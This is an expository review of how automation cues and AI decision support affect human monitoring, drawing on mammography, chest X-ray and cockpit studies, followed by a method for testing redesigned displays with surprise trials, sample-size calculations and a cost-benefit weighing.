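Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that AI support did not harm performance overall. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, their accuracy rose from .93 to .97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and .5 is guessing. They detected 87.2% of the cancers with AI and 81.7% without it, but this difference just missed statistical significance. With AI, they looked closely at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent a second longer on the lesions.

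Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. But overall detection can improve even if radiologists miss more of the cancers that the software does not mark. Suppose the software marks nine cancers in ten, and detection rises by 10 percentage points for these but falls by 32 points for the rest, as in Taib and colleagues' study. Overall detection would still rise by .9 × 10 − .1 × 32 = 5.8 points, about as much as Gommers and colleagues observed. The radiologists in their study may not have missed more unmarked cancers, but the overall figures would be much the same if they had.

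*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a hidden loss. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected lesions and at least two weeks later without them. The researchers had placed the boxes to imitate software that marks 80% of lesions, and told the radiologists to expect this accuracy. The table shows how many lesions each radiologist found, calculated from the published percentages. The unmarked lesions include 12 in images with a box in the wrong place.

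| Radiologist | Marked lesions, without boxes | Marked lesions, with boxes | Unmarked lesions, without boxes | Unmarked lesions, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 of 96 | 80 of 96 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 2 | 79 of 96 | 95 of 96 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| 3 | 61 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Radiologist 2 found 97 of the 120 lesions with boxes and 95 without them. An assessor who saw only these totals would conclude that the boxes made almost no difference, but with boxes this radiologist found almost none of the lesions they left unmarked, down from two-thirds without boxes. The other two radiologists had no such loss. Radiologist 2 also read much faster with boxes, typically spending about 5 seconds on a correctly marked image, while the others spent 13 to 15 seconds. Three people are too few to show how common each pattern is.

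The boxes sometimes widened the search. On correctly marked images, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with a box, but they then examined more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer in total. The researchers describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. They did not compare eye movements for unmarked lesions, where a wider search is most needed, so the effect may not occur there.

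### False alarms and frequent cues

Software that looks for rare events produces mostly false alarms, even if it is fairly accurate. In Kunar's experiment, 305 images had a mark, but only 60 of the marks, or one in five, were on a cancer. Kunar notes that fewer than 1% of real screening cases are cancers. If the same software examined 10,000 women of whom 1% had cancer, it would mark about 2,555 images, and only 60 of the marks, or one in 43, would be on a cancer.

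Operators learn from such odds. If checking a cue carries a penalty of 1 and ignoring a real problem carries a penalty of 20, checking is worthwhile only when more than one cue in 20 is real. An operator would then be right to check cues when one in five is real and to ignore them when only one in 43 is. The penalty for missing a cancer is far higher, so radiologists have good reason to check even unlikely marks. Ignoring a routine cockpit cue may be sensible, even though it can mean missing a real problem.

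Frequent cues can also lose their effect even when they are correct. People respond less to a repeated signal that requires no action, which psychologists call habituation. If a box appears around every new mode name and the pilot expected nearly every change, the box soon stops prompting the pilot to read the name. A better detector would reduce false alarms but would not prevent habituation to correct cues, so the designer would have to show fewer cues.

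The mammography readers did better with AI even on the 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked. They correctly judged 39% of these to be healthy with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area without AI. With AI, two did, although the software had marked three areas. Its suspicion scores for these areas were low, at 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. A score gives operators a reason to dismiss a weak cue without dismissing all cues.

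Readers still took longer on cases with many marks, spending a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more and 25 seconds on cases with none, though cases with many marks may also be harder to read. The researchers advise developers to reduce the number of missed cancers without adding marks. This is difficult with a given piece of software, because lowering the score at which it shows a mark catches more cancers but also produces more false alarms.

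This test is a poor guide to how people respond to alarms after months at work. The readers saw only 60 cases with AI, and examining the image was their whole task. A controller or pilot has to stop doing something else to check a cue, and so has more reason to ignore one that is usually wrong.

### Remedies and whether they work

Some of the best evidence supports showing the cue later. Kunar compared marks that appeared with the mammogram to marks that appeared only after participants had searched it. Participants missed fewer cancers overall when the marks came later, and they did not raise more false alarms. Delaying the marks lets participants form their own judgement before a mark attracts their eyes.

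However, people may search less carefully if they know that marks will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image in the search before the marks appeared than when they had no software. Kunar's participants were also untrained, so the benefit for radiologists could differ.

Designers can delay a cue only when the event doesn't need an immediate response. Before takeoff, a crew could check the flap setting themselves and then compare it with the display's confirmation. A pilot who has only seconds to notice that the autothrottle has disconnected needs the cue at once.

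Letting people request the marks was less successful, because Kunar's participants did so in only 34% of trials. An aid that people rarely consult will neither distract nor help them much. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that Gommers and colleagues are studying whether AI information should appear immediately or on request. They are also developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that radiologists receive its advice only when it is likely to help.

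Limiting cues to rare and urgent changes should slow habituation, and it makes clear to operators that the cues do not cover everything. None of the cueing or mammography studies tested whether limiting cues in this way improves the detection of uncued events. Operators would also expect the cue less, so it would need enough movement or sound to attract their attention without practice.

A cue could also fade after a few seconds, which would remove clutter and free the operator to look elsewhere. These studies did not test this either. The gain may be small, since people in the drone experiment soon began to look elsewhere anyway. Fading would not help operators who think that places without a cue are safe.

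The evidence is mixed at best for using a less precise cue, such as one that marks a whole region so that the operator has to search it. In the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, people missed fewer nuclear devices when the symbol lay exactly over the cued target, so precision did not cause the harm there. *The message matters* finds that when software gives a yes-or-no recommendation, changing the recommendation affects how well people detect rare cancers. A designer who replaces a box with a message therefore still has to test the wording.

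Cues could also give operators more reason to question the automation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which some AI recommendations came with a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image influenced the software. The rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice fell from 36.1% without heatmaps to 17.8% with them. Even the most experienced radiologists had a rate of 30% without heatmaps.

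A heatmap explains a recommendation but does not show what the software left out. A display could shade the part of the scene that a sensor cannot see, or a traffic display could carry a note that it omits aircraft without transponders. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notices make operators look for what the software missed. Shading that appears only when something is hidden from the sensor would probably work better than a permanent line of text, which operators would soon stop reading.

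Like an uncertainty display, such a notice can show only the gaps that the designer knows about or the software can detect. If the software examines an area that contains cancer and wrongly classifies it as healthy, the display will show that area as checked.

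## Testing a redesigned display and deciding whether to keep it

A new display can attract more looks without helping operators catch more failures. It can also help them catch failures while making them miss events elsewhere. A designer can check for both by running a test in this order:

1. Record how often operators look at the indicator on the existing display, under a realistic workload.
2. Change one property of the display, such as its position.
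3. Compare the two versions on looking, detection of automation failures and performance on the other tasks.
4. On each person's last trial, present one unannounced event away from the new display.
5. Weigh the failures operators now catch against the other events they now miss.

### Setting up the comparison

The designer has to measure the baseline with their own operators, tasks and eye tracker. Published dwell shares for the mode annunciator range from 2.5% to about 12%, so using a published baseline could make almost any new display look like a success or a failure. The operators also need to do their usual other tasks during the test, since people in the 1993 gauge experiment caught nearly every failure when they had nothing else to do.

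Most trials should be uneventful. In *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, Foyle and Hooey (2003) recommend making 80–90% of trials normal, so that participants come to expect a working system. They describe engineers who, to avoid wasting simulator time, planned tests of two alerting systems with an alert in every trial or in about 90% of them. In such a test, people wait for the alert. The normal trials also serve as a baseline. If someone flew as well just before a failure as in the normal trials, they were probably doing the job properly when the failure came.

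Changing one property at a time shows which change had the effect. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues varied only the flight director (the steering cues on the primary flight display). Nineteen first officers each monitored four simulated flights, two with the cues and two without. On final approach, pilots tended to look at the display less with the cues on, although experienced instructors at the airline had predicted they would look at it more.

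Analysing only part of an experiment can undo its balanced design. Zaal and colleagues varied the order of the flights and settings so that practice would not favour either setting. But they compared where pilots looked during the final approaches of only two of the four flights, and according to their schedule, each pilot had the same setting on both. They were therefore comparing ten pilots without the cues to nine others with them, so differences between the pilots could have produced the result. A designer should check that each person sees both versions in the part of the test used for the comparison.

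### What each measure can show

Mumaw and Billman describe a sequence in which the operator looks at an indicator, becomes aware of it, understands it, predicts what will happen and acts. Each measure covers only part of this sequence.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell share | How much viewing time the indicator gets on average | When the looks came, or what the operator took in |
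| Interval between looks | How long a change could go unseen | Whether the operator needed to look sooner |
| Time to first look after a change | How soon the operator could have read the new state | Whether the change attracted the look |
| Detection of automation failures | Whether the operator noticed the problem | Why the operator missed it |
| Performance on other tasks | Whether monitoring better made other work worse | Harm from events that the test did not include |

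The longest gaps between looks are more informative than the average gap. An operator who looks every five seconds for a minute and then not at all for nine minutes has looked 12 times in ten minutes, or once every 50 seconds on average. But a failure early in the long gap would go unseen for almost nine minutes.

Designers should compare the time to the first look with what chance would produce. In Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, the monitoring pilots looked at the annunciator every 4.1 seconds on average, so by chance alone a look would follow about 91% of mode changes within ten seconds. Dill and Young therefore compared how much the pilots looked at it around mode changes and during the rest of the flight, and found that they looked slightly less around the changes. But their window included the five seconds before each change,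 which would dilute any effect, so a designer should count only the time after the change.

Eye-tracker errors can also favour the new layout. When an indicator is moved next to the main task, a small error can cause a look at the task to be recorded as a look at the indicator. Dill and Young discarded measurements in which the tracker's confidence was below 60%, along with those furthest from the centre of each area. Such rules help, but the designer should also ask people to look at known points on both layouts and count how often the tracker records the wrong area.

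Some evaluators also score the order in which operators look at their instruments. Mumaw and Billman caution that researchers have validated only a few of these scan patterns, for a small set of values on the primary flight display. A redesign may well change the best order, so operators who no longer follow the old one are not necessarily monitoring worse.

The right control action is the best single sign that monitoring worked. A pilot who changes VNAV ALT back before the descent point has almost certainly noticed the mode and understood it. When the pilot does nothing, the designer needs other evidence to find out where the chain broke:

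- Remarks to the other pilot can show what someone noticed, without adding an artificial task.
- An experimenter can hide the display for a moment and ask which mode is active, though this interrupts the work and may teach people to watch the mode.
- Questions after the flight interrupt nothing, but people may have forgotten what they saw.
- A separate interview about what each mode does can show whether they would have understood the indicator.

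Interruptions and interviews about modes should come after the trials that measure ordinary looking, because they tell people what the experimenter cares about.

### Results that look better or worse than they are

Operators who look at an indicator more often do not necessarily detect more. Dill and Young presented airline crews with 28 approaches in which another aircraft converged on their path and appeared on the navigation display. In 13 of these, neither pilot remarked on the intruder during the conflict, or at all. Yet at least one pilot was looking at the navigation display for about 27% of the time, and the looks lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds on average. An evaluator with only the eye-tracking data might have concluded that these crews were monitoring the traffic well.

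The score depended on what the pilots said, so a crew that saw the intruder but said nothing because they thought it harmless would count as having missed it. The choice of event also mattered. Crews remarked on the intruder in nine of ten approaches in one scenario but only one of seven in another, perhaps because they took some of the conflicts for a normal part of the simulation. If nearly every crew catches an event, or nearly every crew misses it, a test cannot show whether one display is better. A small trial with the old display can identify events of moderate difficulty.

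Drivers can also watch a hazard and still misjudge what their car will do about it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, and its subtitle describes incorrect prediction "despite eyes on threat and hands on wheel". Designers testing a car display should therefore record when drivers brake or steer as well as where they look.

Novelty can bias a test in either direction. People may look at a new indicator more often at first than they will later, as in the magnet-copying experiment. But experienced operators may keep looking where the old indicator used to be. The designer should let people practise with the new layout until they look at the indicator at a steady rate, and then compare the versions.

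Failures are far more frequent in a test than in service. Even if only one trial in ten contains a failure, a participant may encounter several in a day, while a pilot may not encounter one in a year. The test will therefore probably overstate how often operators would detect failures in service with either version of the display. It may also misjudge the difference between the versions, in a direction that is hard to predict. Moving an indicator closer may help most when people already want to check it, in which case the test would exaggerate the benefit. The test would understate the benefit of a cue that attracts the eyes if such cues help most when people have stopped checking.

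### The surprise on the last trial

None of these trials shows whether the new display makes people miss something they have no reason to expect. To test that, the designer needs to include an event that participants have not encountered earlier in the test, in a place where the new display would not help them see it. If the redesign adds automation status to a HUD, for example, the event could be an aircraft on the runway.

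Foyle and Hooey rate each planned event by how much it would disturb later trials. Events with a low or moderate rating can go among the ordinary trials, and a highly disruptive one goes last. In one of their experiments, the HUD showed the captain a wrong taxi route while the map showed both pilots the right one. One first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. After that argument, and after seeing the display fail, the crew was unlikely to behave normally on the next trial.

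Participants need training only for events whose meaning they could not guess. Foyle and Hooey taught pilots about taxiway stop lights because the lights were not standardised and a pilot who had never seen them might not know to brake. They advise against training pilots with aircraft that cut across the taxi route, because pilots already know how to respond and, after seeing two or three, would start looking for more.

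A NASA experiment with a truck on the runway is a good model for the surprise event. *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, 2021) reports that 60 people without commercial pilot training each flew or monitored the last five minutes of a simulated landing. Automation controlled both the flight path and the speed for 20 of them. Another 20 steered while automation controlled the speed, and the last 20 did both by hand. About ten seconds before touchdown, an orange and white truck drove onto the runway at the landing point.

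Several details made the surprise work:

- Participants completed three training landings with no vehicles on or near the runway.
- Six other vehicles were visible near the runway in the test, so the truck was not out of place until it moved onto the runway.
- The aircraft's position triggered the truck, which gave everyone a similar view of it however fast they flew.
- Every landing, including those in training, ended just before touchdown, so nobody found out about the truck by hitting it.
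- The experimenters asked whether participants had seen anything on or above the runway, but mixed this with questions about speed, altitude and scenery.

The scoring affected the results as much as the staging did. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment* (2017), Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues reported that 42 of the 60 participants missed the truck, based on their answers to the runway questions. When Kennedy later also counted people who had described the truck anywhere else on the questionnaire as having noticed it, the number of misses fell to 24. The table shows both scores, along with the results of a second surprise, in which a small aircraft crossed above the runway on the next landing.

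| Automation | Missed truck, first scoring | Missed truck, revised scoring | Missed aircraft on next landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| Partial | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| None | 75% | 40% | 70% |
| All participants | 70% | 40% | 50% |

Under the first scoring rule, people with partial automation noticed the truck significantly more often than either of the other groups. Under the revised rule, only the difference between partial and full automation was significant. The revised rule seems fairer, because someone who describes a truck on the runway has clearly seen it. But a designer should choose the scoring rule before the test, and ideally have someone score the answers without knowing which display each person used.

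This kind of trial works only once per person, as the second surprise shows. With the same scoring, misses fell from 70% to 50%. People with full automation improved most, while those flying by hand hardly improved. The full-automation group probably had attention to spare once they knew what to watch for, and they rated the second landing as more demanding. Full automation had the most misses on the first surprise and manual flying had the most on the second, so an evaluator who tested only people who had already been surprised would have ranked the conditions differently.

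The event may explain part of the change, since the aircraft may have been easier to see than the truck. But Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, which pooled simulator studies of pilots.

The truck experiment compared levels of automation with the same display, so a designer would have to adapt it to compare two displays. Half of the participants, who should be people who will use the display at work, would use the old display and half the new one, with the same level of automation and the same workload. The designer should record braking, steering and go-arounds as well as answers to questions. Afterwards, participants could watch the event again, this time looking for it, to confirm that it was visible on both displays.

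### How many people a surprise needs

Each participant contributes one answer to the surprise trial, noticed or missed, so the test needs many participants. Foyle and Hooey acknowledge that the results often cannot support a comparison between displays. The designer can calculate the required number in advance from the two miss rates the test should be able to tell apart, p₁ and p₂. For two equal groups, the number in each group is

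n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the rates are as assumed.

For miss rates of 33% without a flight-path tunnel and 55% with one, the first term in the brackets is 1.376 and the second is 0.575. The square of their sum is about 3.81, and dividing that by 0.22² gives about 79 people per group, or 158 in total.

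The miss rates for outside events are 27% without a HUD and 36% with one, a gap less than half as large. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the test needs about 417 people per group, or 834 in total. Even this may be too few for a first surprise, because these rates include later, less surprising events. If the rates were higher, at 45% and 54%, detecting the same rise of nine percentage points would take about 480 people per group.

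Few designers can recruit 834 pilots, and most surprise trials are much smaller. With 20 people per group, as in the truck experiment, a test has an 80% chance of detecting harm only if the redesign raises the miss rate from 33% to at least about 76%. A small test that finds no significant difference is very weak evidence that a display is safe. The designer should report a confidence interval for the difference in miss rates. If 7 of 20 people miss the event with the old display and 9 of 20 with the new one, the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer misses with the new display to 40 points more.

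An optimistic estimate of the effect size can make a small sample look sufficient. Kennedy calculated that 22 participants would be enough for her analysis of pupil size, taking the expected effect from a laboratory experiment in which 90% of people missed an object under high mental load and 45% missed it under low load. A display change will rarely have an effect that large.

Measuring response times can reduce the number of people needed, because a time contains more information than a yes or no. About 25 people per group are enough to detect a slowdown of 0.8 standard deviations with the new display, and about 63 are enough for half a standard deviation. The reduction is smaller if many people never respond, because they have no response time. Leaving them out would hide the worst outcomes, so the designer can rank everyone by response time and put those who never responded last.

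Designers can also pool surprise trials from several projects, as Hooey and colleagues did, if the trials use the same event and scoring. They warn that many of their studies tested one pilot at a time, whereas an airliner has two who might notice the event. If the industry agreed on a few standard surprise trials, it could build up a large sample over several years, though pilots would eventually hear about the events.

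### Weighing the gains against the harm

A designer can weigh the gains against the harm by estimating how many misses of each kind the redesign would prevent or cause in service. Suppose, using invented figures, that crews face 20 automation failures they must catch and 4 unexpected outside events every 10,000 flight hours. Also suppose that the redesign lowers the miss rate for automation failures from .50 to .30 but raises it for outside events from .27 to .36.

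- It prevents 20 × (.50 − .30) = 4 missed failures.
- It adds 4 × (.36 − .27) = 0.36 missed outside events.

Since 4 divided by 0.36 is about 11, the redesign is worthwhile unless missing an outside event is more than 11 times as bad as missing an automation failure.

An outside event can easily exceed that threshold. If the typical failure is a wrong mode in cruise, missing it may lead to a late descent and a call from the controller, whereas missing an aircraft on the runway could kill hundreds of people. On these figures, an airline should reject the redesign in that case. If the failures are more like an autothrottle that disconnects on takeoff, the two kinds of miss could be about equally serious, and the airline should keep the redesign.

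The answer also depends on how certain the rates are. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Missed failures prevented | Outside misses added | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 4.0 | 0.36 | 11 |
| Automation failures are ten times rarer | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| The redesign prevents half as many misses | 2.0 | 0.36 | 5.6 |
| Outside miss rate rises by 3 points | 4.0 | 0.12 | 33 |
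| Outside miss rate rises by 15 points | 4.0 | 0.60 | 6.7 |

The reliability of the automation makes the largest difference. When failures are very rare, even a display that greatly improves detection prevents few misses, while it affects the view outside on every flight. The last two rows show roughly the 95% confidence interval for a rise of nine points with 417 people per group. So even a test with 834 people would only narrow the break-even ratio to between about 7 and 33. With 20 people per group, the interval would extend from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of 38, and at the upper end the ratio would be below 3.

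Before seeing the results, the designer should decide with operators and safety specialists how much weight to give each kind of miss. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose weights that save a design they favour. They should consider how likely each kind of miss is to cause harm, since a second pilot, a controller or an alarm may still catch the problem. They should also count harm that the miss rates don't measure, such as slower responses and poorer performance on routine tasks.

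If the result is close, the designer may be able to limit the new display to the situations in which it helps. Suppose half of the 20 automation failures occur in cruise, but only one of the 4 outside events does. Showing the display only in cruise would prevent 2 missed failures and add 0.09 missed outside events, so the break-even ratio would double to about 22. But the display would then change between phases of flight, and pilots might miss it or look for it in the wrong place when it changed. The restricted version would need its own test, with new participants for the surprise event.
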